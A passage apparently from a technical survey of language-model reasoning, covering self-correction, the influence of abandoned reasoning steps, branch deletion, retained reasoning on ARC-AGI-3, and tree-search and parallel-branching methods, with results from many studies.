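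Comparing traces on the same problem would control for the problem's difficulty, but a model might still revise because its reasoning has already gone wrong. To rule that out, researchers would have to intervene, for example by stopping a trace just before a late backtrack and regenerating the rest many times with and without the backtrack.

The scores are another weak point, because a model assigned them and there was no human standard to check them against. In a small audit for *Inherited, Not Invented*, one model judge's labels showed revisions falling from 26.0% to 12.9% of sentences during training, while human experts' labels showed them rising from 1.3% to 15.9%.

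Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also tested whether backtracking patterns could identify failing traces early. After 2,000 words, their rule discarded 21.7% of the AIME 2024 traces and 27.0% of the AIME 2025 traces. Accuracy was 73.5% and 64.5% among the remaining traces, compared with 73.2% and 64.5% in the full sets, so the discarded traces were about as likely to be correct as the ones kept. The researchers count the rule as a success because it did far better than discarding every trace longer than 2,000 words, but that baseline is very weak because these problems usually take several thousand words. Filtering complete traces worked better. A filter based on bursts raised accuracy among the remaining traces to 77.8% and 68.0%, but a simple limit of 10,000 words raised it to 82.9% and 68.0% while discarding fewer traces.

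### Can a model correct itself without outside feedback?

The best-known evidence against self-correction comes from experiments by Huang and colleagues in 2023. They prompted models to answer a question, review the answer and answer again, up to two times. On school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% after two rounds of revision, and GPT-4's fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 41.8%.

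Earlier researchers had reported gains because their programs used the correct answers to decide when to stop. The programs never revised a right answer, so h was zero. When Huang and colleagues used the same procedure, accuracy on the mathematics problems rose to 84.3% for GPT-3.5 and 97.5% for GPT-4. The procedure has little practical use, because it requires already having the correct answers.

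A poor initial prompt can also make revision look useful. Huang and colleagues reran Self-Refine's original prompts on a constrained writing task, and revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they stated the requirements more clearly in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1. In mathematics, Self-Refine showed little gain even in its original results, which *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reproduces. GPT-3.5 did not improve, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 each gained 0.2 points.

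Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* that the problem is general. They asked people and five language models, mostly from 2024, the same questions twice, showing them their own earlier answers the second time. On four-choice mathematics questions, people's average accuracy rose from 83.0% to 88.0%, while GPT-4o's fell from 80.1% to 78.7% and DeepSeek-R1's rose from 94.8% to 95.3%. When the task was to guess the rating that accompanied a film review, people's errors shrank and all five models' errors grew. The researchers report the same pattern for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2.

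Their explanation is that a model's earlier answer contains no new information about the correct one, so rereading it cannot reduce the model's uncertainty. This plausibly explains the film ratings, since a review may not contain enough information to determine the rating. It is less convincing for mathematics, where the question already contains everything needed to work out the answer. A chain of thought adds no outside information either, yet it often helps. A model can fail to solve a problem on one pass and solve it on the next, especially if checking an answer is easier than finding one.

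*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit that view. One task was to assign true or false to each variable so that a logical formula came out true. Finding such an assignment can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the formula. When the models revised their answers without outside feedback, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% and Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%. Across the paper's five columns of model results, revision made right answers wrong in at most 2.1% of all cases.

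Gains were smaller and less consistent on other reasoning tasks. In BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, self-correction tended to help more on subtasks that model judges rated as easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65). Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with independent attempts using the same amount of computation, so some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning a second pass allows rather than from checking.

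*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) provides the broadest recent measurements, covering 29 open-weight models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ), 10 of 28 on school mathematics (GSM8K) and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and correlation (Corr2Cause). The table below expresses some of these results and those of Stav and colleagues in terms of the formula.

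| Model and task | Right at first (a) | Mistakes corrected (c) | Right answers spoiled (h) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logical formulas | 75.6% | 73.7% | 0% | +18.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 19.6% | 37.9% | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | −0.3 |
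| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |

Llama-3.1-70B corrected more than a third of its wrong answers, but its accuracy still fell. It had started with eight times as many right answers as wrong ones, so changing a small share of the right ones was enough to outweigh the corrections. The Phi-4 result is weaker evidence about normal use, because about half of the model's first attempts reached a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens before finishing.

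The largest improvement Zhang found on GSM8K, from 17.4% to 43.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, also calls for caution. The starting score is strangely low for school math problems, and the scoring program counted any answer it could not read as wrong, so some of the "corrections" may have only put a right answer into the required format. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) warns that format repair can be mistaken for self-correction in small and mid-sized models.

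The instruction to revise also affects accuracy. Zhang tested five versions of it with 11 models on BoolQ, and all five lowered average accuracy. The neutral version lowered it least, while pushing the models harder to change their answers introduced more errors than it corrected.

A system could instead revise only the answers that revision is likely to improve. Zhang trained classifiers to identify those answers from signals in the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer reduced accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B on Corr2Cause, selective revision left accuracy at 56.1%, although revising every answer would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang describes these results as exploratory because the surviving records do not establish that every classifier was tested on fresh data.

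Results for repeated rounds of revision also conflict. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) found that small open models kept correcting mistakes over several rounds and changed few right answers to wrong ones. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B became steadily less accurate as it refined its earlier drafts.

The 2023 finding does not hold for every current model and task. All eight reasoning models that Kang and colleagues tested gained at least a little accuracy on average by continuing after their first answer, without outside feedback. Prompting a model to reconsider a finished answer is much less reliable, and it works best when the model can check that answer against explicit conditions.

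### What outside feedback adds

A model can use outside feedback to identify which answers need revision and what is wrong with them. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), models translated reasoning problems into logic programs, which a solver then ran. The model could revise a program if, for example, it failed to compile or had no solution. Average accuracy was 54.6% without revisions and 78.0% with them. Revising a program that does not compile cannot turn a right answer into a wrong one, because the program has not produced an answer.

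Feedback that only marks an answer as wrong is less informative. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested such feedback in an open-ended task with eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to write or find trick questions for a psychological test. Each question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy an existing item from the test. Three model judges assessed every question, and each tested model retried only its questions that failed. In most versions of the retry, it first explained the failure or wrote advice for avoiding it.

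The share of valid questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1%. Because the procedure never sent a valid question back for revision, h was zero by design and the score could not fall. Retrying alone explains much of the increase, since retries that succeeded at the original rate of 23% would have brought the total to about 41%. Asking only for a replacement worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice.

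Of the retries that failed, 85.4% had the same kind of fault as before, compared with 74.7% expected by chance from the mix of faults. In one case, o4-mini chose a well-known riddle from the test, wrote that it was not part of the test, and chose the same riddle again on the retry. The judges agreed only moderately with human reviewers (a kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement), so some of the recorded faults may not have been real.

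Weatherhead and colleagues also report that reasoning models gained less than other models, 3.6 points compared with 11.1. Those figures are inconsistent with the overall gain of 21.1 points. Their results for individual models average about 22 points in both groups, which suggests that reasoning models gained about as much as the others.

Feedback can also make answers worse. Reitich showed Llama 3.2 worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems by Mistral, which was weaker on those problems. Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its 81 mistakes but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral was shown Llama 3.2's solutions instead, it corrected 263 of its 327 mistakes and got 10 of its 173 right answers wrong, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. In a programming experiment, Reitich had a model revise 357 programs that already passed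 their tests. The model broke 28 of them when working alone and 100 when it also received material from another model.

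## Do abandoned steps still influence the answer?

Abandoned steps can still influence the answer because they stay in the model's context after it retracts them. In the 24 game, some of this influence is useful, since the model can avoid an opening that failed. But the same text can also lead it to try similar arithmetic, even after it has written that the attempt was wrong.

### Wrong drafts in the context

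One test is to give a model a wrong solution and measure how much worse it does. In *Contextual Drag*, a Princeton team showed 11 models one or two wrong drafts and told them to check each draft before solving the problem themselves. The drafts came from strong open models, and the team kept only problems that those models solved only some of the time. The table shows average results across four sets of competition mathematics problems, 60 problems in all.

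| Model | Accuracy with no draft | Accuracy with one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost little, and on some of the four sets they lost nothing. The team had picked problems that were hard for the open models. These problems were fairly easy for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so a wrong draft could do less harm. On the 24 game, which the team ran only on open models, Qwen3-32B fell from 78.5% to 43.4%.

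The team also used the 24 game to measure how a draft affects the next attempt. Any formula can be drawn as a tree with the numbers at the tips and the operations at the forks, and the distance between two formulas is the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other. After reading a wrong draft, models wrote formulas closer to it than the ones they wrote without it. This happened even when the team told the models in the prompt that the draft was wrong and warned them not to copy it.

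Some models also did badly after rejecting the draft. When they correctly judged the draft wrong, the Nemotron models did about as well as with no draft, or better, while GPT-OSS-20B stayed far below its normal level. The team then trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it rejected a draft. With a wrong draft in the context, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, compared with 51.9% with no draft. On AIME 2025 it rose only from 18.8% to 20.7%, and the trained model made less use of drafts that were correct.

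These experiments put a complete wrong solution in the prompt, which is not quite the same as a model making a mistake in its own chain of thought.

### Counting failed steps

Feng and colleagues studied such wrong turns in ten models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 mini, DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller models distilled from it, three Qwen3 models, and two GPT-oss models. Each model wrote 16 traces for each of 300 competition mathematics questions and 198 graduate-level science questions, or about 8,000 traces per model.

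Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode off, turned each trace into a graph. Every step became a node, and an arrow ran from one step to another if the later step used the earlier one's result. A new attempt branched off from the step it went back to, not from the dead end before it. Claude also coloured the nodes that belonged to failed attempts, which gave a simple measure:

failed-step fraction = failed nodes ÷ all nodes

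The backtracking chain for 4, 9, 10 and 13 could have seven nodes: the question, 9 + 4, the search that finds no way to make 24, 13 − 9, 10 − 4, 4 × 6 and the final answer. A node counts as failed if it belongs to an attempt the model abandoned. Two nodes failed here, 9 + 4 and the search that followed, so the failed fraction is 2 ÷ 7, or about 0.29. A trace with a wrong answer can have a failed fraction of zero if the model never abandoned an attempt.

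Feng and colleagues compared traces on the same question to rule out differences in difficulty between questions. They subtracted the question's average fraction from each trace's fraction, so a trace with 0.5 on a question that averages 0.3 counts as +0.2. They did the same for correctness, then correlated the two sets of differences. This left out questions that a model always or never solved, because those have no mix of correct and incorrect traces to compare.

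All ten models were more accurate on traces with a lower failed-step fraction, in both mathematics and science. Shorter traces, and traces that spent a smaller share of their text reviewing earlier work, also tended to be right more often, but these patterns were less consistent. Claude's mathematics traces, for example, were right more often when they contained more review. The depth of the first failure in the graph made little or no difference to accuracy. Other researchers found late bursts of backtracking in wrong traces, which is compatible with this result because those bursts concern the last failures rather than the first.

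The researchers also used the fraction to choose answers. They had each model attempt each AIME 2025 problem 64 times and kept the attempt with the lowest fraction. This beat a random choice by roughly 5–13%, generally a larger gain than from choosing the shortest attempt or the one with the least review. It also produced significant gains for every model on the science questions.

This selection test isn't very strong causal evidence, although Feng and colleagues present it as causal. All 64 attempts were already finished when the researchers chose between them, so the lack of a workable approach could explain both the failed steps and the wrong answers, as with late backtracking. The test shows that the fraction helps predict which attempt is right, but finding out whether failed steps do harm requires removing them.

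### Deleting the failed branch

In their second experiment, the researchers did remove them. They took 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-oss-120B, all on mathematics questions. Claude marked where each failed branch began and quoted the first 20 words of every step, so that a program could find the passage in the original text. The researchers then cut the trace off at the end of a failed branch and had the model continue from three versions of what remained:

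- the original text, including the failed branch
- the same text without the failed branch
- the text without the branch, plus a short summary of it

They did this for the first and last failed branch in every trace and generated eight continuations each time, 11,520 in total. The table shows the share that reached the right answer.

| Model | Branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarized |
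|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | First | 20.89% | 29.42% | 28.14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Last | 9.72% | 23.75% | 22.57% |
| GPT-oss-120B | First | 28.05% | 36.41% | 29.51% |
| GPT-oss-120B | Last | 16.50% | 27.33% | 25.22% |

Deleting the last failed branch more than doubled DeepSeek-R1's success rate. Replacing the branch with a summary worked nearly as well, which suggests that most of the harm came from the detailed text of the failed attempt and little from the information kept in the summary. The models had no token limit when they continued, so extra room to finish cannot explain the gain.

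The results for GPT-oss-120B are less consistent. Deletion helped by 8.4 points at the first failed branch and 10.8 at the last. A summary kept most of the gain at the last branch (8.7 points) but hardly any at the first (1.5 points; both figures have standard deviations of about 0.9). Feng and colleagues do not explain the difference. An early summary may influence the model more because the model has little other work to build on, but the experiment did not test this.

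The result shows that an abandoned branch influenced the outcome in these traces, since the model and the earlier text were the same and only the branch differed. The size of the effect is harder to generalize, because every trace in the experiment had ended in a wrong answer.

Suppose half of all failed branches lower the chance of success from 50% to 30%, and the other half raise it to 70% by ruling something out. Traces with a harmful branch end wrong 70% of the time, and traces with a helpful one 30% of the time, so 70% of the traces in a sample of wrong ones have a harmful branch. If the model continued those traces with the branch left in, it would succeed 42% of the time (0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 70%). With the branch deleted, it would succeed 50% of the time. Deletion would seem to gain 8 points, even though failed branches make no difference on average.

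The real effect may well be larger than this example allows, but wrong traces alone are not enough to establish that. A system that deletes failed branches during reasoning cannot identify in advance which traces will end wrong, so it would also delete branches from traces that were going to succeed. The experiment also had no control in which the researchers deleted an equally long stretch of successful work, so some of the gain may come from a shorter context or from a second chance at an earlier point.

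### What deletion can lose

Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning*, tried a much blunter rule. They trained Llama-Nemotron-8B, a small reasoning model, to alternate between scratch work and a short statement of its outcome. Their software deleted each piece of scratch work once the model had written the outcome, whether or not the work had succeeded. In the training data, scratch work averaged 688.5 tokens and an outcome 103.2, so they estimate that deleting the scratch work saves about 85% of the context.

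Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks fell from 73.6% to 67.2%. On AIME 2024 it fell from 63.3% to 46.7%, or from 19 problems to 14. The loss shows that a summary can leave out something that later steps need. It doesn't contradict the gains from deleting failed branches, because this rule deleted good work along with bad. Sarwar and colleagues suggest two reasons for the loss. They had divided the training traces at words such as "wait", which can split a step in the middle, and the model that wrote the training summaries may have missed some conclusions.

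*Contextual Drag* describes a more selective method. The model first writes a general strategy without seeing the draft, then uses it to keep only the steps of the draft that look correct and useful. On the science questions, this raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 16.9% with a wrong draft to 43.7%, compared with 47.0% with no draft. The method at least doubled the computation needed at test time, and it relies on the same model to judge which steps are sound.

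Deleted text can also influence later steps in a way that an auditor can't see by reading the remaining text. To avoid reprocessing the whole context for every new token, the software stores the numbers that the model has computed for earlier tokens. When Sarwar and colleagues' software deletes scratch work, it discards the stored numbers for that passage but keeps those for the outcome, which the model computed while it could still read the scratch work. As Sarwar and colleagues point out, some information from the deleted passage therefore remains available to later steps.

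### When is it right to abandon a line?

The failed-step fraction counts every abandoned attempt against a trace, even if the model was right to abandon it. For example, a model trying to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13 should abandon 9 + 4, which leaves 10, 13 and 13 and cannot reach 24, but not 13 − 9, which leaves 4, 4 and 10 and can. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that separates the two cases by tracking what the model has established so far.

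A language model reads each step of a trace and assigns it one of seven operations. The examples here are for the 24 game:

| Operation | What the step does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Derive | Adds a result | "9 + 4 = 13" |
| Assume | Opens a branch with a hypothesis | "Suppose the last step is 4 × 6" |
| Verify | Records the outcome of a check | "That makes 24, correct" |
| Prune | Closes a branch | "No way to 24 from here" |
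| Confirm | Commits to an answer | "Answer: (10 − 4) × (13 − 9)" |
| Restate | Repeats a result without deriving it again | "So I still have 4, 4 and 10" |
| Meta | Adds no content | "Let me see" |

An ordinary program then applies these operations one by one to build a tree. Each node holds an intermediate result and everything established on the way to it, such as the numbers still unused. At every node, the program also checks whether a correct solution is still reachable. It tries the remaining arithmetic for the 24 game, compares the node with the unique solution for a logic puzzle about a row of houses, and runs a planner for planning problems. Li and colleagues call such a test an oracle. When the model leaves a node, the switch is premature if a solation is still reachable from that node and justified if not.

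They applied this to 11,718 traces from Qwen3-8B and measured the effects of different failures. The token column below gives the median share of a trace's tokens attributed to a failure. For an abandoned branch, this share covers everything the model wrote elsewhere before returning. For an unsupported deduction, it covers the work built on that deduction. The last column compares the odds of a wrong answer among traces of the same length on the same task. If such traces normally have one wrong answer for every four right ones, an odds ratio of 2.9 means 2.9 wrong answers for every four right ones.

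| Failure | Share of tokens | Odds ratio for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a branch that could still succeed | 20.8% | 1.07 |
| Abandoning a subgoal that was still achievable | 46.7% | 1.24 |
| Rejecting a workable branch for a false reason | 37.5% | 0.87 |
| Deriving something the earlier results do not permit | 2.6% | 2.90 |
| Recording a false outcome for a check | 0.4% | 1.70 |
| Committing to an answer that the work or the task contradicts | 4.9% | 10.12 |

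Leaving a good branch too early mostly wasted tokens, since the model often reached the answer another way or came back to the branch. Unsupported deductions made answers less accurate, because the model's own checks caught fewer than a third of the impossible derivations on any task, and the final answer relied on the ones they missed. However, a false reason for rejecting a workable branch wasted tokens instead, as the model returned to a rejected branch in only 5% of cases.

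These are still correlations, and comparing traces of equal length probably understates the harm of premature switching. If abandoning a branch makes a trace longer, and longer traces fail more often, matching traces by length hides that part of the harm. Some of the tokens written after a switch lead to the right answer, so not all of them are wasted.

The tree also shows abandoned lines returning more directly, when the model rejects a hypothesis and later derives something from it anyway. In most of these cases the branch was in fact a dead end. Traces with this failure had lower odds of a wrong answer than other traces of the same length (odds ratio 0.66), but higher odds of running out of tokens before giving an answer (1.42). It was the only one of the 11 failures that became rarer at both steps as model size rose from 1.7 to 8 to 32 billion parameters. Premature abandonment of branches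 did not become rarer.

Models can abandon complete solutions as well as unfinished branches. Between a sixth and a third of failing traces contained a correct solution at some point. After leaving it to search or check again, the model usually committed to a wrong answer or ran out of tokens.

Some developers try to reduce premature switching by making models less likely to produce words such as "alternatively". Li and colleagues found that half of the steps with such words left a branch that could not lead to a solution, so penalizing the words would discourage justified switches about as often as unjustified ones. Only 3.3% of these steps met the study's full definition of premature abandonment, so the words are a poor indicator of it.

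The evidence on abandonment is the weakest part of the study. Four human annotators reviewed a sample of the steps that the system had flagged and confirmed 78% of the unsupported deductions, but only 32% of the abandoned branches and subgoals. Some of the disagreement may be the annotators' error, because the reasoning text seldom shows whether a branch could still have succeeded. The study also uses only Qwen3 models and three puzzle-like tasks with exact oracles. Li and colleagues exclude mathematical proof and work with tools, because no existing program can determine whether a half-finished proof can still succeed.

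### Keeping or discarding reasoning in frontier models

By contrast, a prominent comparison on more recent frontier models suggests that keeping old reasoning helps. It used ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple two-dimensional games without instructions, whose rules a player has to work out by trying things. A program called a harness passes each frame to the model and controls how much of the past goes back into its context.

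OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, leaving only a record of its moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the context passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI wrote a harness that kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages. In OpenAI's test of its own model on the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

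ARC Prize, the organization that runs the benchmark, later made a similar comparison itself. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now has results from two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for OpenAI's newer model at six levels of reasoning effort, including these three:

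| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, for $26,098 | 98.6%, for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, for $40,705 | 99.9%, for $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, for $49,791 | 96.7%, for $23,457 |

ARC Prize highlights the best score under each harness, 62.7% and 99.9%, but those scores come from different effort levels. At matching effort levels, the gap ranges from 36 to 81 points. Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter on the games it solved under both harnesses.

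The Provider Adapter switches on both retained reasoning and compaction, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. OpenAI's test had the same problem. At the lowest effort level, "none", the score still rose by 61 points. If that setting means that Astra did little or no hidden reasoning, the harness had little to preserve, which suggests that retained reasoning may not be the main cause of the gain.

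The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of abandoned lines. The Provider Adapter keeps both useful reasoning and failed attempts, so a large benefit from the useful reasoning could hide some harm from the failed attempts. Failed attempts are probably more useful in these games than in mathematics, because a player learns something about the rules from a move that does nothing, whereas a failed derivation adds no facts that were not already in the question. OpenAI also trains its models with their earlier reasoning in the context, so the Standard harness puts them in an unfamiliar situation.

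A direct test would remove only the abandoned lines of reasoning and compare the answers with those produced from the full reasoning, for both successful and unsuccessful runs. Outside researchers can do this with open models, as Feng and colleagues partly did. They cannot do it with Astra, because ARC Prize can pass Astra's reasoning from one request to the next but cannot read it.

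## How does a system explore several lines of reasoning?

The simplest way to explore several lines of reasoning is to run the model on the same question more than once. A program can instead build a tree of partial solutions and decide which ones to continue, or developers can train the model to open branches itself.

### Independent attempts

Independent attempts can all run at once, but they may repeat each other. If a model opens the 24 game with 9 + 4, a dead end, in 60% of its attempts, then four attempts will all start that way about 13% of the time (0.6⁴).

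In *OPE*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this repetition on HMMT-25, a set of hard competition problems. They drew 256 attempts per problem from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model from 2025. The share of problems solved by at least one attempt (pass@k) kept rising as they added attempts. A majority vote stopped improving after about 20 attempts, because most attempts at the problems it still got wrong ended in the same few wrong answers.

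### Tree of Thoughts

Tree of Thoughts, the 2023 method of Yao and colleagues, compares partial solutions before the model has finished any of them:

```
kept = [the question]
for each level of the tree:
    for each position in kept, ask the model for possible next moves
    ask the model to score every position these moves lead to
    kept = the b positions with the best scores
return the answer from the best remaining position
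```

Here is how it might work on 4, 9, 10 and 13 with b = 2. At the first level, suppose the model proposes three moves and rates the results:

| Move | Numbers left | Rating | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | sure | yes |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | maybe | yes |
| 9 + 4 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | impossible | no |

At the second level, the model proposes moves from both surviving positions:

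| From | Move | Numbers left | Rating | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 10 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4, 6 | sure | yes |
| 4, 4, 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 8, 10 | impossible | no |
| 6, 9, 13 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 6 | sure | yes |
| 6, 9, 13 | 9 + 6 = 15 | 13, 15 | impossible | no |

The last move is 4 × 6 = 24. If every request for moves and every rating takes one call to the model, these two levels take ten calls. The search also wasted one of its two places, because both branches it kept reached the same position in a different order.

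GPT-4's 74% success rate with b = 5, described earlier, is now a historical result, and it came from a puzzle whose moves are short and easy to judge. The method depends heavily on the model's ratings. If the model had rated 4, 4, 10 as "impossible", the program would have dropped that position and never returned to it.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search can return to a branch that scored badly at first. It builds the tree through repeated passes called rollouts, each with four steps:

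1. Start at the question and follow the most promising step at each fork, until reaching a position with no continuations yet.
2. Have the model write possible next steps from there.
3. Continue the line of reasoning and score it, usually with a verifier.
4. Add one to the visit count of every step along the way and update its average score.

A selection formula decides which step is most promising. A common version is:

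value(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) ÷ (1 + N(s, a))

- s is the current position, and a is a possible next step.
- Q(s, a) is the average score of earlier rollouts that took that step.
- P(s, a) is the probability assigned to the step before the search has tried it.
- N(s) is the number of visits to the position, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search took the step from there.
- c sets how strongly the search favours steps it has seldom tried.

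Suppose the search has visited the opening position of the 24 game 16 times, and c is 1. It has taken two of the possible steps 12 and 3 times:

| Step | Q | P | Visits | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 + 4 = 13 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 12 | 0.60 + 0.5 × 4 ÷ 13 = 0.75 |
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.50 + 0.4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 0.90 |

The search tries 13 − 9 next, even though its average score is lower, because an average from only three visits is unreliable. That is the right choice here, since the verifier has scored a dead end too highly.

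Basic Monte Carlo tree search can be slow because it runs rollouts one after another, with each choice depending on the scores of earlier rollouts. In *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 12 rollouts used fewer tokens than a search that kept the best eight lines at every level, with slightly higher accuracy. But some questions took far longer than others, which is a problem for a service with many users.

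Their system runs rollouts in parallel and counts each one as a visit before it finishes. In the example above, the first three workers would take 13 − 9. The value of 13 − 9 would then have fallen to 0.75 and that of 9 + 4 would have risen slightly to 0.77, so the fourth worker would take 9 + 4. Without this adjustment, all the workers would take the same branch.

The system also stops searches that seem unlikely to produce an acceptable answer. It scores a line of reasoning by multiplying the scores of its steps. No step can score above 1, so a line's score can never rise. If the system accepts answers that score at least 0.3, a line with two steps scored 0.5 each is already at 0.25 and cannot reach the threshold. The search can end when every open line is below the threshold. This happened on only about 5% of Math500 problems, so Kim and colleagues relaxed the rule to ignore lines with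 a low-scoring first step. The relaxed rule might end a search that would have reached the threshold. Even the strict rule can end a search that would have found a correct answer, because a verifier can give a low score to a correct step.

Kim and colleagues report that the delay exceeded by only 1% of requests fell by a factor of up to 2.83 compared with sequential search, and by up to 1.46 compared with a system that stops early only after finding a good answer. The system could also handle up to 2.44 times as many requests in a given time, which they say did not reduce accuracy. These figures are best cases, and the models were from the older Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 families.

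### Dividing a task and trying rival solutions

The searches so far compare rival ways to solve the whole problem. Branches can also divide a problem into parts, which Zhang and colleagues call subtasks, as opposed to trials. The two kinds of branch fail differently. Suppose there are three branches, and each succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others:

- If they are subtasks, all three must succeed, which happens 51% of the time (0.8³).
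- If they are trials, one success is enough, and at least one succeeds 99% of the time (1 − 0.2³).

The second figure assumes that the merge selects the successful branch and that the trials fail independently. If all three use the same approach and make the same mistakes, the chance of success stays at 80%.

Trials seem to matter more on harder questions. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis of nine models, trials made up a larger share of the parallelizable steps on Humanity's Last Exam than on an easier set of mathematics problems. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share was 53.1% on the exam and 42.6% on the mathematics problems. A language model classified the steps, and the boundary between trials and the other kind of parallelizable step is not always clear.

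An example from Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Parallel Reasoner*, shows why. Their model had to find the values of x for which (2 − x) ÷ log(2 − log(x − 2)) is defined, using base-10 logarithms. The paper presents the model's three branches as subtasks, but they overlapped so much that they were partly competing attempts at the same problem. Two correctly excluded x = 12, while the third wrongly limited x to values below 10. When the model merged the branches, it rechecked the conditions and gave the right answer, every x between 2 and 102 except 12.

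Branches can also support a main line of reasoning without being parts of the task or rival solutions. In *Second Thought*, software opens four branches while an agent waits for a tool to respond. One checks the agent's assumptions, one recalls earlier instructions, one prepares for likely results and one suggests alternatives. When the tool responds, the software stops the branches and adds their completed notes to the agent's context. The method significantly raised the share of tasks completed in two of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 12.4 and 10.2 percentage points, and made no significant difference in the other seven.

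### Models that open their own branches

Some newer models, like the one in ThreadWeaver, the 2025 system described earlier, determine where to fork as they write. Parallel-R1, also from 2025, is a method that trains a model to write one marker to open a parallel block, other markers around each path, and a summary after the block.

*Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes two modes of Parallel-R1. In "unseen" mode, the model writes each path without access to the others. In "seen" mode, it has access to the earlier paths when writing a later one, so the text is laid out as a tree but the model can use it much like a single chain.

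Native Parallel Reasoner, or NPR, always keeps its branches separate. The model first writes a list of one-sentence plans between two markers. The software starts a branch for each plan, waits for all of them to finish, and has the model write a "takeaway" that compares them. The model can then repeat this process, often to check the result.

To run the branches side by side, the software has to change what the model can read. When a model produces a token, it gives every earlier token a weight, a process called attention. NPR sets the weight between tokens in different branches of the same block to zero. It also changes the position numbers that tell the model the order of the text. Suppose the list of plans ends at position 100 and the two branches are 40 and 70 tokens long:

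| Text | Positions | What the model can read while writing it |
|---|---|---|
| Question and plans | 1–100 | Everything before it |
| Branch A | 101–140 | The question, the plans and branch A so far |
| Branch B | 101–170 | The question, the plans and branch B so far |
| Takeaway | From 171 | The question, the plans, both branches and the takeaway so far |

Both branches start at position 101, so neither appears to follow the other. The takeaway starts after the longest branch. The branches can also reuse the computations the software has stored for the question and plans.

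In Zhang and colleagues' system, Parason, the model marks each branch as a subtask or a trial. The software treats the branches as tool calls, sends each one to a separate worker and puts the results back into the main text. A formal grammar prevents the model from writing markers in an order the software cannot run. Parason does not change the model's attention, so it is easier to add to existing software than a new attention pattern.

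### How training rewards branching

A model has to learn the format before it can use it well. When Wu and colleagues simply required NPR's format from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 47.5% to 17.5%. They therefore trained NPR in three stages, using the same 8,000 problems in each:

1. Reinforcement learning rewards right answers in the correct format and penalizes format errors. The model still writes its branches one after another, and later branches can read earlier ones.
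2. A program collects solutions with a right answer and a valid format. The original model then learns from these examples with the branches separated.
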